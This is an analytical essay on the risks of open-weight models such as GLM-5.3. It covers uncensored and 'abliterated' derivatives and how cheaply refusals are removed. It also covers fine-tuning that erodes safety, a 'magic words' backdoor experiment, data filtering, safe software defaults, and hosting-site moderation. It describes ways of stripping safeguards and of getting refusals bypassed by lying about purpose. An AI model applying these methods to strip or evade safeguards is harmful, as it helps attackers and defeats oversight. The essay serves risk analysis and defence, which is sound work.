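The early access probably reduced the risk a little. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, which gave defenders that long to prepare for a downloadable model of roughly the same ability. Z.ai's delay accounted for two of those weeks. The rest came from Anthropic's decision to keep its weights private and from the time Z.ai needed to catch up. Two weeks is enough to fix an urgent flaw in one program, but many organisations take much longer to install the fix.

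GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks had more than doubled since GLM-5.2 on both Z.ai's and Japan's tests. The risk from Z.ai's newest model therefore probably rose even as the company's safety practice improved. The safety work is unlikely to have caused that increase through risk compensation, since Z.ai was already publishing the weights of its best models before it introduced the delay.

The precedent could eventually matter more than the two-week delay itself. A company that has accepted hacking ability as a reason for a short delay may find it harder to argue that a more dangerous model needs none. But delaying a release will also hurt a company more if its competitors don't delay theirs. In August, GLM-5.3 was level with Kimi K3 on a broad index of AI ability, so Z.ai could have lost its place among the leading open-weight developers if it had waited several months.

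## Open models with their refusals removed

Within days of Z.ai publishing GLM-5.3's weights, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration was selling access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It could do this because a model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry or programming. Refusal training changes those weights, and anyone who has a copy can change them again.

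Refusal training also leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, reports the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone removing the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model about weapons or hacking, which keeps the cost low. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorism and AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a case in which less than $200 of retraining cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%. Larger models are harder to change, but Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200.

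Safeguards can also disappear by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous biology. The method soon stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A small software team that trains a model further on its own documents might weaken the model's safeguards in the same way without noticing.

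### Counting uncensored models

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its researchers used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, each holding the files of a model or dataset, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them.

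| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Blend of an uncensored model with others | 547 |
| Dataset for malicious training | 178 |
| False match | 5,367 |

A similar search of GitHub found 44,705 candidates, and 1,643 of them were applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. The study classed 411 of these applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, the other 1,232 as ambiguous, and none as harmless. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document processors 16% each. Nine applications existed specifically to generate malware.

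Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The 25% also depends on a broad definition of malice, which covers hacking, fraud and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only about 6% of the GitHub applications that Lin and colleagues examined were malicious.

A repository count is also a poor measure of use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, roughly seven each, and a star only means somebody bookmarked the project. But the search missed private copies and Chinese hosting sites, and GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per query cut off some searches in Chinese and Japanese. An "uncensored" label also does not guarantee that a model answers everything. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

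### From maker to application

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work, and developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In November, a new tool let people remove refusals with one command. Over the next four and a half months, developers published an average of about 338 of these models a month.

The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. About 155 a month came from other or unknown methods, which is still well above the old rate, so the tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. About half of the tool's users published more than one model, compared with 25% to 31% of people who used retraining. The number of makers rose from about 640 to 1,055.

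A mostly separate group repackages these models, compressing them to fit on a home computer by storing each parameter less precisely. Only 24% of makers also repackage models. Three accounts published 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies, and the largest takes requests from the public. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, most of which had not been uncensored. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, usually under other people's accounts, so deleting the original leaves the model available.

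New applications began to multiply months before the one-command tool appeared, which suggests that application developers were not simply using whatever was on offer. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with growth speeding up in mid-2025. 10a Labs connects the growth with a registry that lets users install a compressed model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

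The choice of models fits this explanation. Models made by Hartford, the developer who objects to built-in refusals, power 499 applications, largely because the registry offers them by default. Another maker's models have been copied about 1,800 times but power only 109 applications, although some of those applications are among the most popular. The timing is weaker evidence, because writing software with AI also became easier during 2025, so applications built on ordinary models may have multiplied just as fast.

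Some people use these models without installing anything. The study found 110 applications that connect to the messaging service Telegram, where the user only has to message a chatbot.

### Services that sell access

Commercial services also let customers use these models without installing them or buying a powerful computer. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. It commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and volunteers then published 73 copies of that version. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that used the uncensored model or Venice's programming interface, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot that was marketed to criminals.

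Abliteration sells more capable models. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that they still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. But TechCrunch's testers got the service to write code for stealing passwords from Chrome and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen, according to Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026). SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports the co-founder's argument that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do to "move as fast as possible". The company added a cheaper model in October, while programmers around the world were rushing to fix two serious flaws in PHP, a language that about 70% of websites use.

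The supplier of a hosted model has a chance to notice an attack in progress, which it would not have if the model ran on a private machine. Abliteration advertises that it keeps no record of what customers send or receive, so it has given up much of that chance. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a hypothetical service of this kind operating from a permissive country, but Abliteration operates from California.

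### Side effects of removing refusals

Abliteration claims on its website that its method removes refusals and leaves everything else alone. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested this idea on two other models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, comparing each with a version that a well-known maker had stripped of refusals.

Each model played the research director of an investment fund and used the same analysts' reports to predict whether a share price would rise or fall, a task that involved no harmful requests. The predictions covered 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks, and each model made every prediction five times, for 21,600 decisions in all. The original models never refused, so any difference between the two versions was a side effect of removing the refusals. Fafuła chose share prices because weekly movements are nearly impossible to predict, so the answers reflect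 a model's inclinations more than its skill.

| Change after removing refusals | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.7 → 2.7 | 3.5 → 1.3 |

Both modified models were more optimistic than the originals, including in weeks when the market fell, and used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Their stated confidence rose in one and fell in the other, so nobody could have predicted that change without testing each model. None of the models predicted prices well. The modified versions still followed the required format every time, so general damage probably doesn't explain the changes.

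Fafuła had registered the prediction about optimism in advance. The finding about words of doubt is more tentative, because he finalized the word list after the experiment. Both modified models came from the same maker, and the experiment covered one task in one language, so it can't show that uncensored models are reckless in general.

It does show that safety tests of the original model may not apply to the modified one, even on tasks where neither would refuse. This matters most for agents, which make many decisions in a row with little supervision. A person overseeing an agent may rely on its expressions of doubt to decide when to step in. The modified models expressed doubt less often, but when they repeated a prediction, their answers changed about as rarely as before. Someone who picks an uncensored model to process documents only because it is easy to install could get an agent that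 handles risk differently.

### What attackers and defenders gain

A model without refusals makes a catastrophe more likely only if it is capable enough to help cause one and the user couldn't easily have got the same help elsewhere. Most of the 3,471 originals are probably not capable enough. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop and about a hundredth the size of GLM-5. The few made from the most capable open-weight models matter far more to the risk than the total number of models does.

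Removing an open model's refusals may add little for a skilled attacker. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the unmodified model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but a skilled attacker can make a request look like routine security work.

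An expert attacker gains more from having a capable model than from removing its refusals. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 took a day to turn unknown browser flaws into a web page that steals files for an Anthropic researcher, who gave the work less than an hour of attention. An expert could already do such work, but with the model could attempt it against many more targets. Removing the refusals mainly saves the expert from rephrasing some requests and prevents an occasional refusal from interrupting a long automated attack.

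A novice has more to gain, because someone who doesn't understand a task can't easily disguise it or break it into innocent parts. *Guardrails Under Test* reports the first run of a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27, only 57% of answers were full refusals. Compliance with the same request rose from 17% when the user openly wished to cause harm to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. So even a novice can often get past an ordinary model's refusals by lying about their purpose.

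Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with what a competent person would have found through equivalent web searches. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. The usual objection, that a determined person could find the same information with a search engine, therefore fails for some requests. But the category includes both explosives and pandemic pathogens, and accurate instructions for a bomb don't imply a danger to millions. The benchmark also graded only text, and a novice would still need materials, practical skill and time to recover from mistakes without getting caught.

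Sceptics add that terrorists adopt technology slowly and prefer whatever is cheap, simple and reliable. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts this but argues that an uncensored model on a private computer fits that description well, and that nobody can monitor it or cut off access. It also reports more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases are evidence that attackers use AI, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without it or how many involved uncensored models. The article's greater concern is individuals who become radicalised online. A patient, encouraging chatbot could help them along over many conversations. This danger is serious, but it is closer to the many separate harms in the sum model than to a single catastrophe.

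Legitimate security researchers often face refusals too, as Hugging Face did before it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that such work involves submitting large amounts of material from a real attack. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

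These are good arguments for open-weight models but weaker ones for removing refusals, since GLM-5.2 did the job with its refusal training intact. An uncensored model is more useful for imitating an attacker to test a company's defences. A commercial developer could meet some of that need by giving vetted researchers a less restricted model, though a small team in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for access.

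### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that removing its refusals exposes less. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers left out everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents for the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models' other abilities didn't suffer.

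The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated text, which had ruined the other safeguard, made no difference.

But retraining on 300 million tokens isn't a large obstacle in itself, since it took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone able to do that could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the right text would be harder, because even the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model could also use the missing information when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, so an agent that can search the web could recover some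 of what its developer left out. Adding the scrambling method helped, but no combination of defences held up when retraining was combined with supplied text.

In a newer experiment, reported in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found filtering much easier to undo. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a model on text with the most medical fifth removed, then trained it further on medical papers until it predicted their wording as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with about a billion parameters, this further training took only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

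They also tried suppressing the knowledge by adjusting the model, once every 50 training steps, to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. Restoring the knowledge then took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as without suppression. A common method of erasing knowledge after training raised the figure only to 0.15 million. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. General performance hardly changed, but the model became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

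The two experiments give different figures for filtering partly because they measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked models questions about biological threats, while the other experiment measured how well models predicted the wording of medical papers. A model can get better at that partly by learning how doctors write, which may take far less text than learning the medicine. Both experiments used models much smaller than the open-weight ones that cause most concern, so it is uncertain how long either method would delay a determined attacker with GLM-5.3 or its successors.

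*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes earlier findings that filtering out unwanted material can also make it harder to train a model to refuse correctly on that subject. Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for general skills. Hacking builds on ordinary programming, and GLM-5.3 improved at it by practising during later training, so removing documents about attacks would probably have achieved less.

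Where filtering training data works, it can reach people who would never choose a safeguard themselves, because everyone who modifies a model inherits the gaps in its knowledge. 10a Labs' figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the uncensored repositories were built on models from four companies, Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. If those four filtered their training data, thousands of hobbyists and repackagers would pass on those gaps. But an attacker seeking a biological weapon would need only one capable model from a company that hadn't filtered its data.

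## Safe defaults and added effort for careless developers

A software default is what a program does when its user makes no choice. Defaults reach developers who never think about safety, as do gaps in a model's knowledge.

Few of the small teams in the survey of downstream developers looked up how safe their base model was. Such a team still has to download a model, run it with some program and perhaps train it further with a script that somebody else wrote. Nobody on the team will read a paper about preserving refusals, but if the script's author has read it and built the method in, the team's model keeps more of its refusals. A few toolmakers therefore make choices for thousands of developers, and those choices can make models more or less safe.

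### How developers lose safeguards without noticing

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one job. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nothing in the examples is harmful. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, using a single pass through the data. They gave the models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

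| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (text) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (text) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The researchers followed Meta's official instructions for Llama 2, and OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of passes through the data, so bad technique doesn't explain the lost refusals. When they changed the weights faster or used smaller batches of examples than Meta recommended, Llama 2 generally lost more of its refusals.

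*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists four later studies that found the same thing. The damage can be much larger than in the first experiments. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. In the worst case, training on 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers had done the refusal training for at least some of these models themselves, so a large company's model may hold up better.

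Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen at random did about as much damage as those that conflicted most with refusal training, and so did those that conflicted least. This suggests that developers can't prevent the damage just by removing the few unusual, conflicting examples to which an earlier explanation attributed it. The damaged models still had a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last stages of processing. A few examples of refusals were enough to restore the old behaviour.

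The repair takes little effort for a developer who knows something is broken. *SPQR* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning, image generators often produced pictures as good as before, or better, while harmful output returned. A developer who checks only whether the product works will conclude that the fine-tuning went well.

If a careless company fine-tunes a capable model, accidentally removes its refusals, and puts it on a public website, the accident helps people who couldn't have removed the refusals themselves. An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need the accident, because they can remove the refusals deliberately.

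### Where a default can sit

Somebody chooses a default at each stage between the company that trains a model and the person who uses it.

| Place | What usually happens if nobody chooses | A safer default | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Refusal training comes with the weights but wears off easily | Leave dangerous material out of the training data too | Under 1% of training compute in one experiment, and perhaps some related knowledge |
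| Fine-tuning library or service | It trains on the user's examples alone | Add examples of refusals, then test the result | Slightly longer training, and possibly more needless refusals |
| Program that runs the model | It passes every request to the model | Screen requests with a second, smaller model | Memory, delay and some wrongly blocked requests |
| File format | New models mostly use a format that can't run code | Refuse older formats unless the user insists | Some older models won't open |
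| Agent's permissions | The agent can often do whatever its user's account can do | One folder, no internet access, and a request before anything more | Interruptions and unfinished tasks |

Qi and colleagues tried the safer default for fine-tuning by mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-graded answers was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without the refusals. Doubling the refusals to 1,000 didn't help further. The original model's share was 5.5%, so the refusals prevented a little under half of the increase from fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' success in restoring refusals suggests that a short repair at the end of fine-tuning might do better. They also found that LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, lost fewer refusals at first, but the protection weakened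 as the amount of training data grew.

The program that runs a model could help even after the model's safeguards have been damaged. When Guo and colleagues made every reply begin with a fixed refusal phrase, compliance with harmful requests fell by 50% without any change to the weights. A program can't begin every answer with a refusal, so it would first need a way to recognise harmful requests. Such programs already influence which models developers use. One registry, for example, made uncensored models easy to install.

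An agent's permissions deserve more attention than their place at the bottom of the table suggests, because they also limit the damage when a model misbehaves unprompted. Users are more likely to loosen them than any other default. A person who has approved forty harmless steps in an afternoon will be tempted to approve everything in advance.

### From pickle to safetensors

Developers have already gone through one large change of default, in the files they use to share models. The danger was that a malicious file could harm whoever opened it. That is much less serious than a catastrophe, but the change involved many of the same developers, and researchers have measured what they did.

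For years most people saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions, such as one to delete every file on the machine. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a short description of them, so a file contains nothing to execute.

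At first, developers had to choose the safetensors format. Hugging Face offered a tool that converted a model and sent its owner the new file as a proposed change, which the owner only had to accept. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 43,596 of these proposals. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. Some had good reason to hesitate, since a few converted files were corrupt or performed worse. But only 27 proposals had drawn two or more comments from people, so most owners seem to have ignored the offer without considering it. In a sample of older repositories that added safetensors files, 98.7% also kept the old file.

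Hugging Face also made safetensors the default format after an outside security audit, described in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, found it safe. The company's widely used transformers library began to load the safetensors file whenever a repository had both kinds, and later to save new models in that format, according to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.35.0*. With the second change, even developers who had never heard of the problem published safe files by default.

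*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, or 9.3%, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures don't measure a decline from 44.9% to 9.3%, because the earlier count includes repositories older than the change in default. They are consistent with a default that changed what new repositories used but left old files in place. Safetensors adoption may be far lower among less popular models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites an estimate that only 6.6% of models had adopted the format.

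The remaining 9.3% includes models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so it isn't simply the work of careless developers. Some models need to store more than a table of numbers, and safetensors can't store everything that pickle can.

PyTorch, the main library for building such models, added a second protection. Since version 2.6, it has by default blocked any instruction in a pickle file that isn't on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model this protection would block. Some libraries built on PyTorch therefore switch the protection off. One of them, flair, does so for a language model with more than a million downloads, so anyone who follows that model's usage instructions loads it without the protection by default.

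Developers gave up little by switching from pickle to safetensors. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) reports that safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast as pickle files for all 11 models tested. Saving was slower for large models, by at most about eight seconds. In one discussion that Casey and colleagues read, a developer told a doubter that the point was speed more than precaution. A fine-tuning script that preserves refusals would probably spread more slowly, because it offers no gain in speed and protects strangers, whereas safetensors protects the person who opens the file.

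### How strong defaults are

Psychologists have studied defaults in decisions about matters such as vaccination, organ donation and money. *When and why defaults influence decisions* pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. In a choice between two options, people picked the preselected one about 27 percent more, according to *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article by the same researchers in Behavioral Scientist.

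The true average is probably smaller. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't, so an average of published results tends to be too high. This bias was severe in research on nudges, the broader category of small changes to how choices are presented. A large analysis had put their average effect at 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected it to 0.04, and another team got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for attempts to change people's behaviour without paying them.

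Those corrections average defaults with many other interventions, so they don't show that defaults fail. The critics at the blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions at all, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some nudges may work. Effects also vary widely across studies of defaults, from strong to negative.

One reason for the disagreement may be how long people take to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports experiments in which defaults helped when people decided quickly and made little or no difference when they took longer. This fits developers well, since a programmer with a deadline will keep the script's defaults, but somebody who has spent a weekend considering whether models should refuse will not.

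None of these experiments tested software that applies a default without showing the user a choice. A person filling in a form sees the ticked box, but many developers never learn that their library has a setting for file formats. The repository counts are therefore better evidence about AI tools than the psychology experiments are.

### Factory passwords

Computer security has a longer record, including what happens when a government makes the safe default compulsory. In 2016 a program called Mirai scanned the internet for home routers, cameras and similar devices and tried 64 well-known factory logins on each. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it infected over 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak. Attackers used the infected devices to flood other computers with traffic, and one attack left people unable to reach Twitter, Netflix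 and PayPal. Much of the harm from the device owners' carelessness fell on other people.

*Easier Said Than Done* (2023) collects advice from British, American and Dutch authorities telling device owners to change the factory password. A few hundred manufacturers could have spared millions of people this step. Bursztein wanted manufacturers to get rid of shared factory logins. Britain asked them to follow a voluntary code in 2018, then passed a law banning universal default passwords and easily guessable ones, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

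*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the British technology ministry, DSIT, measured compliance just before the ban began on April 29, 2024. Six years after the voluntary code, only 17 of 33 manufacturers met the password rule for all their products. About 30% hadn't finished, and the rest thought the rule didn't apply to them. Yet 85% expected to comply by the deadline. These figures may overstate compliance across the industry, because the researchers had identified 394 manufacturers and most wouldn't or couldn't take part.

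Shared passwords now look uncommon. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a check of 170 consumer devices that found default passwords in 4.7% of the manuals. A manual may not match the device, and the figure can't show how much of the improvement came from the ban.

But the least careful manufacturers are still selling insecure devices. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Kimwolf, a newer network of more than two million hijacked devices. About two-thirds are cheap television boxes with no login protection, and nearly every model one researcher tested shipped with a powerful debugging mode switched on. When the consumer group Which? checked online marketplaces in the first two days of the British law, it judged that 248 of 282 listings for cameras and doorbells broke a separate rule on publishing how long a product will get security updates.

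Moving the decision from owners to manufacturers reduced the number of people who had to be careful, but the danger then depended on the worst manufacturers. AI tools have the same weakness. A safe setting in PyTorch does not protect the users of a library whose author has turned it off.

### Registration, waiting periods and licence clicks

Defaults work on people who don't make a choice. Friction adds effort or delay for people who do choose, and if it works at all, it works by making some of them give up.

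Clicking to accept a licence takes a second and stops hardly anyone, and many services built on uncensored models already ignore their licence terms. A waiting period can stop people acting on impulse, such as a teenager who wants to try something shocking, but not people who have planned ahead. Registration does more because applicants must give a name, which leaves a record for investigators, though they can lie. Hugging Face lets a model's owner require people to request access, but Casey and colleagues found this requirement on only 2 of 1,034 older repositories that predated safetensors and were still in use.

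Requirements that add effort also last longer at a hosted service than on downloadable weights. Once one approved person has reposted the weights elsewhere, everyone else can download them without filling out the access request form.

The main objection to added effort is that it falls mostly on honest users. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people want a model and 10 of them intend harm. If registration turns away 5% of the honest users and 20% of the malicious ones, it stops 2 attackers and about 500 other people. Those 500 would probably include many students, people without an employer to vouch for them, and small teams in a hurry. That tradeoff may be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that writes rude stories.

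Honest users also learn to bypass safeguards that cause too much friction. Qin and colleagues tested the scanner that Hugging Face uses to warn people about suspicious pickle files, and it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Someone who has seen several false alarms has little reason to heed the next one. Some libraries turn off PyTorch's protection, which Kellas and colleagues attribute to convenience and pressure from users.

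Safety measures add less work for developers if only removing a protection takes extra effort. PyTorch users can still load a blocked file, but they have to approve the additional functions it needs. Most people never reach that step, and those who do can no longer bypass the protection by accident.

### Developers who have already decided

Safe defaults influence indifferent developers but don't stop those determined to avoid them. Someone who wants a model without refusals can delete the line of the script that adds refusals to the training data, or use an older copy without that line.

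Even a company that keeps the weights private and controls all the fine-tuning can't rely on a compulsory safety default. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each ending in three "magic words", together with 100 refusals of the kind a safer service might add automatically. On ordinary harmful requests, the model's answers got the worst grade only 4.2% of the time, so it might well have passed a routine safety test. With the magic words added, the rate rose to 63.3%.

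Other people's defaults may never reach well-funded companies in a hurry, because these companies often write their own training software. Their in-house defaults could still matter a great deal. The few worried employees at such a company might find it easier to change a setting in a shared script than to persuade every team to do extra work.

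## What hosting sites and payment firms can block

A developer who deletes the safe setting from a script still needs somewhere to host the finished model if others are to use it. Most choose one of a few websites, the largest being Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models.

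A hosting site stores model files, helps people find them and sometimes handles payments. The people who repackage models for home computers also depend on it, and a few accounts do much of that work. A site that refuses to carry a model can therefore affect thousands of developers without persuading any of them that safeguards are worthwhile.

### From rule to removal

To remove a model, a site needs a rule that the model breaks. Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. This leaves the status of uncensored models unclear, because someone who strips out a model's refusals may have designed it to answer every question rather than to help with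 attacks in particular.

Two other clauses would let the company act anyway. One, in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, lets it moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. The other, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty for Australian users. Read literally, it would seem to rule out uploading a model that never refuses a request.

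The site then has to find the models that break its rules. Hugging Face scans files for malicious code, but the scan won't detect a model that writes ransomware, because the model's weights contain no ransomware. The company also relies on reports from users. Its help page, *Moderation*, says that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so the uploader can see the complaint.

Some uncensored models are easy to find because they are labelled. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the site had tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" means that someone has found and disabled the part of the model's internal processing that triggers refusals. A maker could avoid a search for these words by choosing a bland name, but then people looking for an uncensored model wouldn't find it either. To catch unlabelled models, the site would have to run them and see what they refuse,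 which takes little computing power for a small model but a lot for one the size of GLM-5.3.

Hugging Face can restrict a high-risk model without deleting it. It says it may show the model less prominently, ask the owner to make it private, make users request access, or disable access altogether. It can also suspend the owner's account. An owner who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

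The one well-documented removal of a hacking model shows how hard these decisions are to predict. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, for the AI news site Transformer, that Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 in early October that was labeled in its name as abliterated for offensive cyber operations. The same maker's other abliterated GLM-5.3, which the maker claims refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, stayed up behind a page where users must accept conditions. An unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 also stayed up.

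Hugging Face left up another maker's GLM-5.3 derivative, which is described as built for offensive cybersecurity and was supposedly tested on writing ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. So an openly stated harmful purpose may not be what gets a model removed. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the two models differently. It may have received a complaint about only one of them.

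Copies of a model can reappear after a hosting site removes it. The site can recognise an exact copy by computing a fingerprint of the file, but compressing the model or training it slightly further changes the fingerprint. Most copies are under other people's accounts, so a thorough removal has to delete those copies and any modified versions too. It also has to happen early, before people have saved the files on their own machines.

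Even if hosting sites removed all of GLM-5.3's derivatives, the original would still be available, and its safeguards were weak in outside tests. Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once its safety restrictions were removed, so the derivatives do save users some effort. But to keep the hacking ability itself off its servers, a site would have to refuse Z.ai's official release, which many companies and security teams want for legitimate work.

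### Nvidia's purchase and other sites' rules

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, but on December 4 they still needed regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The agreement doesn't seem to have changed Hugging Face's written content rules so far. ConductAtlas captured the content policy in August, when it was still dated April 10, 2025, and had found no change in its daily checks by October 21.

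It is hard to tell whether Nvidia would make them stricter. Huang promises to keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and mentions safety and model evaluation among the areas where Nvidia could help. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and publishes hundreds of its own, so it gains when more people use them. The US Justice Department is also asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). That gives Nvidia a reason to be cautious about removing other companies' models, even dangerous ones.

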